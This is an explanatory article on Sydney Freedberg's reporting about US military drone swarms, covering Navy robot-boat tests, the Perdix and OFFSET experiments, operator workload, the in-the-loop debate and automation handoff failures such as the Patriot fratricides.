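# Sydney J. Freedberg Jr.'s reporting on military drone swarms, from Perdix to OFFSET

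## Who is Sydney Freedberg, and what is a drone swarm?

Sydney J. Freedberg Jr. is a journalist who covers military technology for Breaking Defense, a news site for readers in the armed forces, politics and the defense industry. One of his subjects is the drone swarm, a group of robots in the air, on water or on land that share information and coordinate their actions among themselves. The US military ran a series of experiments with swarms in the 2010s. In his articles from those years, Freedberg asks what the machines can do on their own, how many one person can supervise, and who decides to fire.

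### The reporter and his sources

Freedberg began covering defense in 1997 at *National Journal* magazine. He has worked at Breaking Defense since 2011 and was deputy editor for the site's first decade, according to its staff page. He is now a contributing editor who mainly covers cyber, robotics and artificial intelligence. The site started in 2011 as AOL Defense, and Breaking Media, a trade news publisher, bought it in 2013, according to Small Wars Journal.

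Swarms are a small part of his reporting. His author page at Breaking Defense shows that in 2012 he was writing about shipboard lasers, a jet-engine plant in Connecticut, the Navy's shipbuilding plan and the law of the sea. His 2021 stories there include one on howitzer shells with a range of over 100 kilometers and another on how to fire a 105 mm cannon safely off the back of a Humvee. He writes about robots as a generalist who has covered a lot of weapons programs, many of them late or troubled.

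Three of Freedberg's articles matter most here. *Naval Drones ‘Swarm,’ But Who Pulls The Trigger?* (Freedberg, October 5, 2014) reported on a Navy test of robot boats on the James River in Virginia. *Centaur Army* (Freedberg, 2015) explained the Pentagon's plan to pair people with machines. *Artificial Stupidity* (Freedberg, 2017) covered accidents in which an automated system needed a person to take control and the person was not ready. Breaking Defense also ran a story on a second Navy boat test in late 2016, but it is unconfirmed whether Freedberg wrote it. The first two articles came before OFFSET, a research program on swarms for fighting in cities, and before the best-known aerial test, in October 2016, when three fighter jets released 103 small Perdix drones, according to the Department of Defense.

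Freedberg is a well-placed source. For his story in Breaking Defense (2014), he had a briefing from Rear Admiral Matthew Klunder, then chief of the Office of Naval Research (ONR), which funds the Navy's science. He also had written answers from ONR's spokesman, Peter Vietti, and an interview with Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. But the Navy chose what to show and when. Freedberg asked who would actually pull the trigger on an armed robot boat. After some back-and-forth, Vietti replied that ONR had not studied that in the test, and that operational details beyond a general assurance were classified. By pressing, Freedberg learned that the test had left the question unstudied, but a reporter without a clearance has no way to get the classified details.

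The same dependence limits how much one news story can confirm another. Defense One's *Inside the Navy's Secret Swarm Robot Experiment* (2014) also drew on a Klunder briefing, so where the two outlets agree about the boats, both may well be repeating one admiral's account. Scharre, the outside expert in all three of Freedberg's articles, is not entirely independent either. In 2015 he headed a project on future warfare that Robert Work had founded before becoming deputy secretary of defense, the Pentagon's second-ranking official. Freedberg disclosed the connection. Scharre's agreement with Work is still useful, though the two are former colleagues.

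Breaking Defense also has commercial ties to the defense market, and its staff page lists sales directors who plan campaigns for clients there. Those ties do not seem to have softened the 2014 article. Freedberg opened by granting that the Navy was "justifiably proud", then turned to the question it had not answered. He also marked where the officials' information ended and his own reasoning began, writing "There are some things, though, we can deduce." That habit lets readers weigh the officials, the expert and the reporter separately.

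### Five measures of a swarm

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's long-range research and ran OFFSET, uses the word "swarm" more carefully than news reports, which often apply it to any large number of drones in the air at once. In a video whose text Hoffman (2017) reproduced, DARPA warns against thinking of swarms as simply large collections of robots and names five characteristics that define them. Timothy Chung, OFFSET's manager, told DARPA (2017) that the program's experiments were meant to speed up understanding of what swarms can do in cities. Chung (2021) later presented each characteristic as a scale from simple to advanced in *OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET)*.

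| Characteristic | Simple end | Advanced end |
|---|---|---|
| Number | About ten robots | About a thousand |
| Complexity of each robot | A basic vehicle with one mission system | A capable vehicle with several, able to make complex decisions in unstructured surroundings |
| Complexity of the group's behavior | Robots follow a leader in formation, over fixed communication links, by scripted rules | Robots maneuver fluidly, keep a changing network alive and adapt to one another |
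| Mix of types | Identical vehicles with identical payloads, all in one domain such as the air | Different vehicles and payloads, in several domains |
| Interaction with people | Fixed functions or remote control | Free and intuitive exchange between person and swarm |

The table is useful mainly because a group can rank high on one scale and low on another. A contributor to War on the Rocks, an online magazine on military affairs, imagines a battle that shows the difference. Blue has 500 drones flying scripted formations under a single operator, and each drone picks a nearby enemy for itself. Red also has 500, but its drones assess the situation together and assign one drone to each target. The two sides are equal in number but differ greatly in group behavior. The difference would show quickly, because several Blue drones can be used up on the same target while another enemy passes untouched.

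DARPA's scales describe how advanced a swarm is, but they don't define what separates a swarm from an ordinary fleet. Even a string of identical drones following a leader counts as a simple swarm on the chart. In The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, experts require at least three drones that act autonomously and coordinate much as flocking birds do. They also separate swarms "in number only" from those that can cope with changing conditions. Their example is a 2022 test in China in which dozens of drones flew through a bamboo forest, which was impressive but did not involve enemy fire.

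Much of what is now called a drone swarm doesn't meet a strict definition. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, from the London defense institute RUSI, prefers the term "Single Operator, Multi-Platform" for current technology, in which one person runs several machines. It adds that swarms have appeared in live-fire trials but not on any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. The most useful test, regardless of the number of drones, is probably whether they exchange information and any of them changes what it does as a result. Interest in true swarms has not faded. Jensen (2026), in *The Art of Swarming*, argues that they could give attackers back the advantage now that cheap sensors and long-range weapons have made it deadly to gather forces in one place.

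### Why the Pentagon wanted something other than the Predator

Freedberg compared the robot boats with the Predator, the American drone that became famous for missile strikes. Nobody sits inside the Predator, but Defense One explained that two people operate it from elsewhere, a pilot who steers and a second crew member who works the cameras and other sensors. Freedberg wrote that the pilot controls every action, including launching a missile. Even the more advanced Global Hawk and Triton, unarmed drones that can fly themselves from one point to another, had people watching their control screens at all times.

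A Predator takes two people to fly, so thirty aircraft flown the same way would need sixty people at the controls at once. Klunder spoke of one person controlling "10 or 20 or 30" robot boats. In the James River test, one sailor oversaw 13 boats, and Klunder said that a maneuver that used to take 40 people now took one. That ratio is an official's figure from a staged exercise with no live weapons, so it is better evidence of what the Navy wanted than of how many people it would need in a war.

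The Office of Naval Research (ONR) added, by Freedberg's account, a few thousand dollars' worth of circuitry to small craft the fleet already owned, rather than designing a new vessel. ONR advertised that several robot boats together cost a fraction of the price of one large crewed ship, and that an enemy who fired on them would put no sailor at risk. The price comparison is a little generous, since a handful of small boats cannot do most of what a large ship does. Still, a navy can accept losing cheap boats with nobody aboard, so a commander is willing to give them riskier jobs.

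Jamming is the hardest of these problems for a remote-controlled aircraft. The Predator depends on an unbroken, high-bandwidth data link because its pilot steers continuously and needs constant feedback. An enemy who can drown out that link with radio noise does not need to shoot the aircraft down. Breaking Defense's *Swarm 2*, the story on the 2016 boat test, reported that ONR had designed its boats to use as little bandwidth as possible when communicating with their overseers and each other. A boat that plots its own course needs only an occasional order, so an enemy can still jam its radio but gains less by doing so.

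### The Third Offset Strategy

These wishes became part of a larger policy, the Third Offset Strategy, which was the background to Freedberg's reporting from 2014 to 2017. In Pentagon usage, an offset makes up for an enemy's advantage with a different kind of strength. War on the Rocks' *Is the U.S. Military's Plan to Keep its Edge Fatally Flawed?* describes the first, President Eisenhower's reliance on nuclear weapons in place of an army large enough to deter the Soviet one. The second began in the 1970s and rested on precision-guided weapons, as The Washington Times (2015) recounted. Work became deputy secretary in 2014, when the department was "strategically adrift" after a dozen years of war, his former aide Greg Grant told Manea (2025). In Eliason's *An Interview with Robert O. Work* (2017), Work said that China and Russia had nearly matched America's networks of sensors and guided weapons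 and had invested heavily in ways to disrupt those networks. His answer was to add artificial intelligence and autonomous systems to the American networks. Because software is easy to copy, Work emphasized people and what he called human-machine teaming, in which the machine helps a person make better decisions faster. His favorite illustration, which Freedberg relayed in Breaking Defense's *Centaur Army* (2015), was a 2005 chess tournament in which two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat a field of grandmasters and supercomputers. Chess players call such a pairing a centaur, after the half-human, half-horse creature, and the human has the final say over each move. The War on the Rocks article argued that the third offset lacked the clear economic logic of the first two.

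### In, on and out of the loop

A centaur in combat may not have time to think about its next move, as it would in chess, so the argument over military robots is mainly about the person's role in the machine's decision. Three phrases describe the possible roles. Suppose a robot patrol boat is guarding a harbor and an unknown vessel heads toward it.

With a human *in the loop*, the boat detects the vessel and reports it, but does not move to intercept until a sailor approves. With a human *on the loop*, the boat sets off to intercept by itself while a sailor watches on a screen and can call it back. With the human *out of the loop*, the boat intercepts and nobody can step in, whether because the designers left no way to do so, events move too fast or the radio link is down.

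The officials' accounts include all three. The Navy promised the first for weapons, saying a sailor would have to initiate any fire from the boats. The Office of Naval Research's *Autonomous Swarmboats* (2016) describes something close to the second for patrol work, with "only remote human supervision." In that test, the boats distinguished friendly craft from hostile ones and followed the hostile ones, while the operator only had to watch but could overrule them. Work accepted the third for a few jobs. He said a learning machine would have to solve the problem immediately in a cyberattack or when missiles were arriving at six times the speed of sound, and Freedberg concluded that no person would have time to intervene.

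These phrases describe a single action, not a whole machine. The harbor boat might dodge a buoy with nobody involved, trail the stranger with a sailor on the loop, and open fire only with a sailor in the loop. So an official's assurance that there is "always a human in the loop" means little until the official says which action the human approves. Vietti's assurance covered "the actual engagement of an enemy," but left unclear whether the sailor approves each burst of machine-gun fire or only names the target once.

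Jamming can also take a sailor out of the loop without anyone choosing it. If the radio fails, a sailor on the loop can no longer override the boat, and a boat that needs approval to act will keep waiting for it. In the James River test, ONR had any boat that lost contact stop dead in the water, which is sensible on a Virginia river with other traffic. Freedberg pointed out that in a war the enemy could cause that loss of contact on purpose. He concluded that a robot fit for battle, like a soldier, would have to know the rules for using force well enough to follow them without constantly asking.

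## What did the swarm experiments show?

### The James River, August 2014

In the Navy's first big swarm test, thirteen robot boats escorted a crewed control ship on the James River, with one sailor in charge of all the boats. The ship stood in for an aircraft carrier, or something equally valuable, passing through a dangerous chokepoint such as the Strait of Hormuz off Iran. A tester then drove a "suspicious" craft toward it. Freedberg reported in Breaking Defense that the sailor ordered the five most autonomous boats to stop the intruder while the other eight kept escorting the ship.

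After that order, the five boats found their own way. They ran CARACaS (Control Architecture for Robotic Agent Command and Sensing), software that Defense One traced to NASA's Mars rover. Freedberg added that it was originally meant to coordinate construction robots working far from Earth. Such robots can't wait for a person to answer every question, so the software suits a navy that expects jamming. Each boat kept sending the others its sensor data and planned route. The five used that information to avoid one another and the civilian traffic on the river, reach the intruder as a group and block its path.

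The test stopped there. Klunder told reporters that the boats had loudspeakers, flashing lights, a high-powered microwave device and .50-caliber machine guns, and that they could have destroyed the target. But the test did not settle who would fire the weapons.

So a person decided that the intruder was a threat and which boats should respond, and the boats plotted their own routes. That is a real achievement, but a smaller one than "13 boats, one sailor" suggests. Robert Brizzolara, the ONR program officer behind the work, made a more modest claim in an article reposted by CNAS (2014), the think tank where Scharre worked. He said the new thing was having five boats operate together with no humans on board. Five is therefore a better measure of the swarm than the more familiar 13. Those five also faced only one intruder, and the published accounts mention no attempt to jam them.

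Two reporters gave different accounts of Klunder's timetable. Defense One wrote that the system would be fully operational the next year, while Freedberg wrote that Klunder expected a full-scale operational demonstration within a year. Even Freedberg's more cautious version was optimistic, since ONR's next major test came two years later and was still an experiment.

### Chesapeake Bay, autumn 2016

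For the second test, ONR used only four boats and gave them a duller job, guarding the approach to a harbor. The fullest account is *Swarm 2*, the Breaking Defense story from that December. It has no byline on the site, but military writing from the following spring cites it as Freedberg's, so it is very probably his.

The story starts with a problem that the 2014 software had already solved. When two boats detect the same vessel from different angles, the software has to work out that there is only one vessel. The James River boats could combine their sensor data into a shared picture of what was around them. But each boat then chose its own course, and because they all had the same programming, they tended to react in the same way. The story compares the result to small children playing soccer, who all run after the ball and leave nobody in goal. An enemy could exploit that by sending one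 boat to draw the whole swarm away and a second through the gap.

ONR's new software let the boats make a plan together. Brizzolara explained how this differed from the 2014 software by describing runs with two intruders instead of one. When the first intruder appeared, the four boats assigned one to shadow it while the other three stayed on patrol. When the second appeared, another boat went after it, leaving two to guard the harbor. With the 2014 software, he said, all four might have chased the first intruder. This was his judgment of the older program, and he did not report running the two versions side by side.

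The boats also had more to choose from. In 2014 they had two behaviors, escorting a friendly ship and attacking a threat. In 2016 they had four:

- patrol an area;
- classify a vessel as friendly or hostile;
- track it with sensors;
- trail it, meaning follow it closely.

Programmers could add more behaviors to a shared library, and Brizzolara hoped many kinds of vessel would eventually use it for different missions. CARACaS already worked on more than 15 types of small craft, and parts of it were running on the Sea Hunter, then the world's largest unmanned vessel.

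The boats made more of the decisions themselves this time. According to the Office of Naval Research, they decided together which of them would approach an unknown vessel, judged whether it was suspicious and called on the others to help follow it, while a remote supervisor received status updates. In 2014, by Freedberg's account at the time, the sailor had pointed the boats at their target. The 2016 story describes the earlier boats as detecting and reacting to threats "without human intervention", which is inconsistent with the 2014 account. The 2014 account is more detailed and was written closer to the event, so it is probably more reliable.

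Classification is the least reliable part of the result. Waves move both the camera and the target, and rain, fog and humid air distort the picture. Brizzolara's team looked at recognition software from other projects but needed a solution made specifically for watercraft. Neither ONR nor Breaking Defense gave an error rate. ONR had also specified in advance which types of craft the boats should treat as "enemy" and which as "friendly", but a real attacker might well use a fishing boat.

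The test did not include an attack, because ONR had not loaded that behavior. Commander Luis Molina of ONR nevertheless said that the technology let unmanned ships "overwhelm an adversary". The test, in which four boats followed visitors around a bay, is weak evidence for that claim, but much better evidence that a small group of machines can divide up a job and hold some of its members back.

### Perdix

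The same month, the Pentagon tested a much larger group in the air, made up of hand-sized drones called Perdix. Each weighs 290 grams, has a wingspan of just under a foot and can fly for a little over 20 minutes. Engineering students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) designed Perdix, and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory began adapting it for military use in 2013. The Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office, which looks for new uses for weapons the military already owns, paid for the work because a fighter jet can eject the drones from the dispenser that normally releases flares.

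Freedberg had seen one of the drones months earlier. In Breaking Defense's *DepSecDef Work Details 2017 Budget* (2016), Robert Work asked readers to imagine an aircraft flying against an air-defense system and dropping 30 of them, which would "form into a network and do crazy things." Motherboard was among the outlets that repeated the remark, and it credited only Breaking Defense. Freedberg conducted the interview, in which Work calls him "Sydney," and took the photograph of the drone on Work's office table. A colleague, Colin, contributed to the story.

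Work also said, "We've tested it and it works." It is not clear what he meant by "it". The largest earlier swarm that the Strategic Capabilities Office later listed had 20 drones, flown at an exercise in Alaska in 2015, and the office listed no test against air defenses. Thirty is the capacity of a standard flare dispenser, as Motherboard noted, so Work may have been picturing one full load. Work did not explain the "crazy things". Freedberg suggested, as his own guess, that the drones would act as sensors or decoys.

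On October 26, 2016, three F/A-18 fighters released 103 Perdix drones over China Lake, California. The Department of Defense announced the test the following January, a day after CBS showed it on *60 Minutes*. Freedberg does not appear to have written about it, so the account below relies on officials and other reporters.

Perdix has no leader, so an enemy cannot leave the swarm without instructions by shooting down one drone. According to the Strategic Capabilities Office's *Perdix Fact Sheet*, every drone communicates with every other, and they make decisions jointly, adapt to one another, and adjust when drones drop out or join. The fact sheet does not explain how the drones reach agreement, which is the hard part. A swarm of 103 drones has 5,253 possible pairs, and a swarm of 1,000, the top of DARPA's scale, would have 499,500. The drones could pass messages through neighbors instead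 of linking every pair, but the rapid growth in pairs helps explain why enlarging a swarm involves more than adding drones.

A person still chooses the swarm's task. Steering a hundred drones one at a time would overwhelm anybody, so the operator calls a *play*, as a sports coach does. A play is a prepared group task, such as watching over a field. The drones work out how best to carry it out, but they cannot switch to a different play. The Strategic Capabilities Office presents this limit as an advantage, since an operator can predict what the swarm will do without managing every aircraft. But a swarm facing something its plays don't cover has to wait for a person to notice.

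The Pentagon's video of the test shows the drones flying in a line, a horseshoe and a circle, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Office Launches Swarm Of 103 Micro UAVs*. These shapes are weak evidence that the drones were coordinating with each other, because drones in a light show can make them by following a script. Air Force Magazine's *Perdix Program Could be DOD’s Pathfinder to Progressive Projects* (2017) offers better evidence. William Roper, the office's director, told the magazine that testers pulled drones out of the group in flight to see whether the others would notice and pass the news on. They also checked whether the swarm could recognize a returning drone and readmit it. Officials called this "self-healing", and Roper said the software had passed.

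Much of the difficulty was in getting each drone to work after release, before it could join a swarm. A Perdix leaves the aircraft cold, starts its computer while falling and has to detect which way is up. Many early ones never communicated back or failed because of the cold. At China Lake more than 90 percent survived the release, so at most about ten were lost, and the team sent a kill signal to any drone that failed to respond within 60 seconds. Roper was proudest of the last maneuver, which his team thought of at the site and programmed into the drones within hours.

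Roper was evaluating his own program, though, and his team was still working through the data eight months later. The survival rate is the only performance figure he gave the magazine. The drones did not yet have their military payloads, and neither Roper nor the Pentagon described any enemy trying to jam them or shoot them down.

### From demonstration to battlefield

Perdix seems to have stalled after that. In September 2016 Roper planned to decide in about a year whether the drone was ready for the Air Force, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Office Amassing Flight Tests Of Expendable Micro UAV*. After the big test, his office looked for companies that could build 1,000 of them. By mid-2017 it was designing a seventh generation, and the armed services had not decided what they wanted from it. Some years later, Defense Daily's *DIU Director Proposes Swarming Drones as Candidate for Future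 AFWERX Prime Program* reported that the director of the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, was still only proposing swarming drones as a candidate for an Air Force development program. There appears to be no public report of any service putting Perdix into regular use.

The war in Ukraine was a harsher test of the underlying idea. In late 2023 both sides boasted of small drones that could recognize a target and home in on it, including a version of Russia's Lancet and Ukraine's Saker Scout. In Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn’t*, from February 2024, Freedberg explained that this would have mattered because a drone that guides itself the last stretch is hard to jam and doesn't need a skilled pilot watching its video all the way in, so one person could oversee a swarm.

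Freedberg concluded that the new drones had made no measurable difference after more than four months at the front. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security told him she was skeptical of the claims for the Saker Scout. The journalist David Hambling noticed that the words "target locked" no longer appeared in recent Lancet videos and concluded that the Russians had withdrawn the target-lock feature. Freedberg said nobody could confirm this without the drone's code or Russian documents, but the three experts he consulted found it plausible.

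The reasons were partly physical. Recognizing a target takes a fast chip, which needs power and cooling, and even the upgraded Lancet carries less than seven pounds of explosive, so there is little room for a computer. Cost was another reason. Volunteers were assembling many of the war's drones on kitchen tables, and Pettyjohn thought both armies would rather buy a lot of cheap ones and expect some to get through. Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory, told Freedberg that perfection was the wrong standard, because a 20 percent improvement is often good enough for a country fighting for its existence.

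Kott's point has held up, and Freedberg's headline included the words "so far". In March 2025 Breaking Defense (2025) reported findings by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that autonomous navigation had raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. Ukrainians could often use one or two drones for a job that used to take eight or nine. This large gain makes the 2024 verdict on self-guided drones out of date, but it doesn't amount to swarming, because a drone can steer itself to a target without coordinating with any other. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War reported that people also still had to tell the targets apart.

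Breaking Defense's *Swarm Wars* (2024), Freedberg's second drone report that year, describes a four-week trial of defenses against drone swarms, held in June at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. Up to 50 drones at a time converged on one target. Some weighed under 20 pounds and others over 1,000, and they came in at different heights, angles and speeds. Eight companies brought nine defensive systems, armed with guided rockets, machine guns, jammers and small interceptor drones. Colonel Michael Parent, one of the officials in charge, said that no single weapon could beat such an attack. He also said that defenders must avoid engaging the same drone several times while others get through. This is a version of the children's soccer problem.

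Officials would not tell Freedberg how well the defenses had done. His article also does not establish whether the 50 attackers coordinated with one another or only arrived on a common schedule. Yuma therefore shows that the Pentagon took massed drones seriously, but not that anyone had a working swarm to use against it. By September 2026, Lockheed Martin (2026) was advertising its own defensive swarm. According to the company's account of its product, the drones had formed a three-dimensional "wall" at an Army event to block an opposing swarm.

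### Does a true swarm exist yet?

In *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet*, Bates and Quick (2025), who wrote the imagined battle between Blue and Red, say they have seen no true drone swarm anywhere, after interviewing at least a hundred experts. They don't count Chinese light shows, drones that follow a leader, or a hundred drones under one operator. They require a group that keeps a shared, current picture of its surroundings and jointly decides what to do next, even as members fail and radio links drop. They argue that better AI in each drone won't produce this, because even clever drones act as individuals if they can't agree on what is happening.

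Fink and Westlake (2026) give the opposite answer in *NATO Drones*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, where they write that Ukraine already uses swarm systems in combat. They describe a scene in which linked drones fly toward the enemy and software helps determine which is best placed to continue, given its position, payload and chances of survival. A person confirms the target and decides whether to strike. They report that software from the company Swarmer has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, many under heavy jamming.

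Both pairs have something to sell. Bates runs a start-up that licenses the kind of software the article urges the Pentagon to buy, and Fink and Westlake write, referring to swarms, that "we develop these systems". These interests help explain why one pair sees a gap in the market and the other sees a proven product, though they are no reason to dismiss either.

Some of the disagreement is over what "swarm" means. If coordination among the machines is enough, the four boats on Chesapeake Bay were a swarm in 2016, and so was Perdix if the fact sheet is accurate. Bates and Quick use a stricter definition and discuss neither test. On paper, Perdix meets most of their definition because it has no leader, its drones make decisions together, and the group closes up after losses. But there is no public evidence of it doing this while an enemy interferes.

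Ukraine could supply that evidence, but the figure of 100,000 missions "supported" doesn't show how many drones flew together. A typical deployment of Swarmer's software has reportedly involved only three, one scout and two bombers, which would fit RUSI's doubts about the scale of swarming in Ukraine. Three drones that decide among themselves which of them goes on are a small swarm even by a demanding standard, but if a computer at the command center decides, Bates and Quick would call it central control, with a single point of failure. Fink and Westlake write that the drones can divide tasks when communications are disrupted, which suggests that the drones decide among themselves.

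Small swarms probably exist and are in use, but the large, self-organizing kind that Work and Roper talked about has not yet been seen in a war. Size may not be the main obstacle to making swarms useful. The benefits Jensen expects depend on commanders having a clear idea of how to use them, which *The Art of Swarming* explores for Kaliningrad, the South China Sea and the Baltics.

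## How many drones can one person supervise?

Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can run at once *fan-out*. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich tied fan-out to how long a robot can work usefully without a person, which they call neglect time, and how long a person must then attend to it before leaving it alone again.

fan-out = (time alone + time needing attention) ÷ time needing attention

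Suppose a patrol drone can fly alone for 270 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of its operator's time. Each drone occupies the operator for 30 seconds out of every 300, so one operator can attend to ten drones in turn, and a hundred drones would need ten operators. But if a single 30-second order could set a group of ten drones to work for 270 seconds, one operator could run ten groups, or a hundred drones. The Predator has a crew of two, so its fan-out, the number of drones per operator, is one half.

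These figures are upper limits, because they allow no time for the operator to rest or decide which drone to look at next. They hold only if the drones need help one at a time. Group orders save time only while no drone in the group needs individual help. If each of a hundred drones needed 30 seconds of individual attention once an hour, the operator would spend 50 minutes of that hour providing it.

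*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) notes that fan-out, the number of machines one person can supervise, varies widely with the task, the controls and the behavior of the swarm. A claim that one person can run 30 boats or 100 drones therefore means little unless we know what the machines were doing.

### OFFSET

In DARPA's OFFSET program, which ran from 2017 to 2021, people gave orders to groups of robots. The program aimed to give a small infantry unit up to 250 air and ground robots. Chung laid out three missions. Fifty robots would isolate a target within two city blocks for up to half an hour, a hundred would raid an area of four blocks for an hour or two, and 250 would seize eight blocks over four to six hours.

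Two contractors, Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman, each built a complete system with its own library of *tactics*, similar to Perdix's plays. Raytheon's library included patrolling an area, cordoning off a building and exploring the inside of one. Other companies and universities contributed through 35 smaller projects, in rounds that DARPA called swarm sprints.

*Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) describes one tactic in which five drones inspected the outside of a building, four for the walls and one for the roof. The commander only had to choose the building. A central program called the dispatcher then picked the nearest free drones with the right cameras, and each drone planned its own route. This central assignment made the group less of a swarm than one whose drones divide up the work themselves.

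The drones' batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes, so a three-hour mission required constant replacements. In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Julie Adams, a robotics professor on the Raytheon team, explained that a drone low on power could request a substitute without involving the commander. In fan-out terms, this lengthened the time the group could work alone.

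Raytheon's commander wore a virtual-reality headset and looked down on a three-dimensional model of the town. The commander used a controller in each hand to turn or enlarge the model, point at a building and choose a tactic from a menu. Icons showed each robot's battery level, equipment and current job. Northrop Grumman's system accepted gestures the operator sketched on a screen. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) also lists augmented reality and mobile phones among the interfaces.

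The table compares the swarm sizes DARPA planned with the most robots the Raytheon team used. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports the team's numbers from the third experiment on.

| Experiment | Date and place | Planned size | Raytheon team's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| FX-1 | October 2018, Camp Roberts, California | 50 | – |
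| FX-2 | June 2019, Fort Benning, Georgia | 50 | – |
| FX-3 | December 2019, Camp Shelby, Mississippi | 100 | 55 aerial, 30 ground |
| FX-4 | August 2020, Joint Base Lewis-McChord, Washington | 100 | 50 aerial, 60 ground |
| FX-5 | January 2021, Camp Shelby | 250 | Cancelled |
| FX-6 | November 2021, Fort Campbell, Tennessee | 250 | 139 aerial, 44 ground, up to 100 simulated |

DARPA counts six field experiments because it includes an event at a fire department training site in New York that is not in the numbered series. The Raytheon team planned to bring at least 250 physical robots to the last one but had only 183. DARPA's figure of more than 300 combines the two contractors' robots.

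Crowding at launch also limited how many robots the team could use. The robots' satellite positioning could be off by as much as five meters, so the team kept them five meters apart in a launch area that DARPA had deliberately made small. When many drones took off together, they blocked one another's paths, and a blocked drone had to hover while it looked for another route, draining its battery.

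It is unconfirmed whether Freedberg covered OFFSET himself, so this account relies on DARPA and the engineers who took part.

### Did one person really command a hundred robots?

Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with "Yes!" They collected data from two commanders during twelve shifts in November 2021. Because of rain, four of those shifts used only simulated robots. Each commander wore a microphone and a chest strap that measured heart rate, breathing and posture. Software used these and other readings to estimate the commander's workload every five seconds. It counted a score of 60 or more as overload and 25 or less as too little work. About every ten minutes, an experimenter also asked the commander to rate workload, stress and fatigue from 1 to 7.

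Of 12,181 usable workload estimates, 377 (about 3 percent) were in the overload range, and none was in the range for too little work. But on November 16, with important visitors watching, one commander was overloaded for 16 percent of the first 35 minutes. The commander normally waits for blocked drones to sort themselves out, but this time began giving extra orders early to get the swarm moving.

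The longest overload came the next day and lasted four and a quarter minutes. A faulty network had kept almost the whole swarm on the ground, and the commander was struggling to get orders through. So the commander's workload did not depend only on the number of robots in the air. Starting a prepared mission plan took little effort, but choosing individual robots took a lot. One commander felt "red lined" when the automatic selection was unreliable. The same commander described "flying blind" at another point, when the robots' reported positions were at least half a minute out of date.

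One person probably directed about a hundred robots, but not a hundred physical ones at the same time. In the Oregon State interview, Adams said the team had deployed over a hundred vehicles simultaneously. On the visitors' day, the commander had 91 physical robots and later 30 simulated ones, and sent out 103 different robots over the two-hour shift, so at least 12 of those were simulated. The team planned to use 118 physical robots the next day, but restarted with 81 after the network trouble. It put 140 in the launch area for its last shift, when two commanders shared the work.

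Even when one person supervised a swarm, other team members changed batteries, watched for safety problems, ran the dispatcher and told the commander which tactics to use. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how Northrop Grumman divided the work among five roles. The commander kept track of the situation but did not direct the swarm. An operator turned the plan into tactics, a "swarm health engineer" watched the network and individual robots, and others handled operations in the field. An army estimating how many soldiers a swarm would save would have to count all of these people.

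The study's measurements were also incomplete. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload from a model of somebody supervising a single aircraft. That is a serious gap because the job is largely visual. The noise meter kept failing, and the researchers filled in the missing values statistically. Stress appears to have inflated some estimates of physical effort, so these problems don't all bias the result in the same direction.

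Both commanders had helped develop the system and had been on the project since 2017. They were also looking for printed codes that stood for bombs, fighters and civilians, which a camera can recognize much more easily than the real thing. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a less reliable recognition system could increase the workload. The study measured how busy the commanders were, not how many mistakes they made or threats they missed. The study is good evidence that an expert can direct a very large group through prepared tactics, but weak evidence about what an ordinary soldier could do under attack. Adams called it a first step rather than a final solution.

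Losing drones may not immediately make a supervisor's job easier. Hunt and colleagues showed 34 people seven-second clips of up to 24 simulated drones and asked them to name the color of one that disappeared. After a small drop in the number of drones, people tended to report a higher workload than when the number had stayed the same. With bigger changes, this effect faded, and accuracy fell when the swarm suddenly grew. Watching colored dots is very different from commanding a battle, but the result is a reason to doubt that workload rises and falls immediately with the size of the swarm.

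### The handoff problem

A low workload can also be a problem, because people with little to do stop paying attention. Freedberg's 2017 series *Artificial Stupidity* covers this danger in automation generally, not in swarms. Crowder (2017), in *As if people weren’t dumb enough*, highlighted the series' main claim that people and AI working together are often "stupider than the sum of their parts." This is nearly the opposite of Work's centaur, in which the pair is better than either alone.

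Freedberg's *Fumbling the Handoff*, the second article in the series, is about the moment when control passes between machine and person. In 2009 the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 switched itself off after the airspeed sensors froze, leaving a surprised crew in charge. They stalled the aircraft and 228 people died. In a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the car's Autopilot did not detect a truck, and the driver did not realize he needed to brake. Scharre suggested these cases and the Patriot case to Freedberg. They illustrate how a handoff can fail, but the rate of failure can't be estimated from three selected disasters.

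The Patriot, an American missile-defense system, is the most relevant of the three because it is a weapon. Of 11 Patriot launches in the 2003 Iraq war, two shot down allied aircraft, the first a British Tornado. The Patriots were in automatic mode, firing at incoming threats unless a person overrode them. Much of the software came from an older system for stopping nuclear missiles high in the atmosphere, where almost anything on the radar would be hostile and letting one missile through could kill millions. The Patriot worked lower down, among friendly aircraft, but its operators didn't know that its software was still biased toward firing.

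After the Tornado's two crew members died, the Army tried to put people back in control. It kept the computer in automatic mode so it could keep tracking targets, but put the launchers on standby. Then a sensor glitch produced a false report of a missile. An officer ordered the crew to "bring your launchers to ready," meaning they should prepare to fire. This reconnected the launchers to the computer, which fired at once and killed a US Navy pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* adds that the Pentagon's investigation found the automated functions had contributed to mistaking friend for foe.

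Scharre told Freedberg that when the person in the loop is complacent or inattentive, "You have the illusion of human judgment." That description fits the Tornado case better than the Navy jet case, in which a person did make a cautious decision but did not know how it would affect the machine's actions. Keeping people alert would not alone have prevented that.

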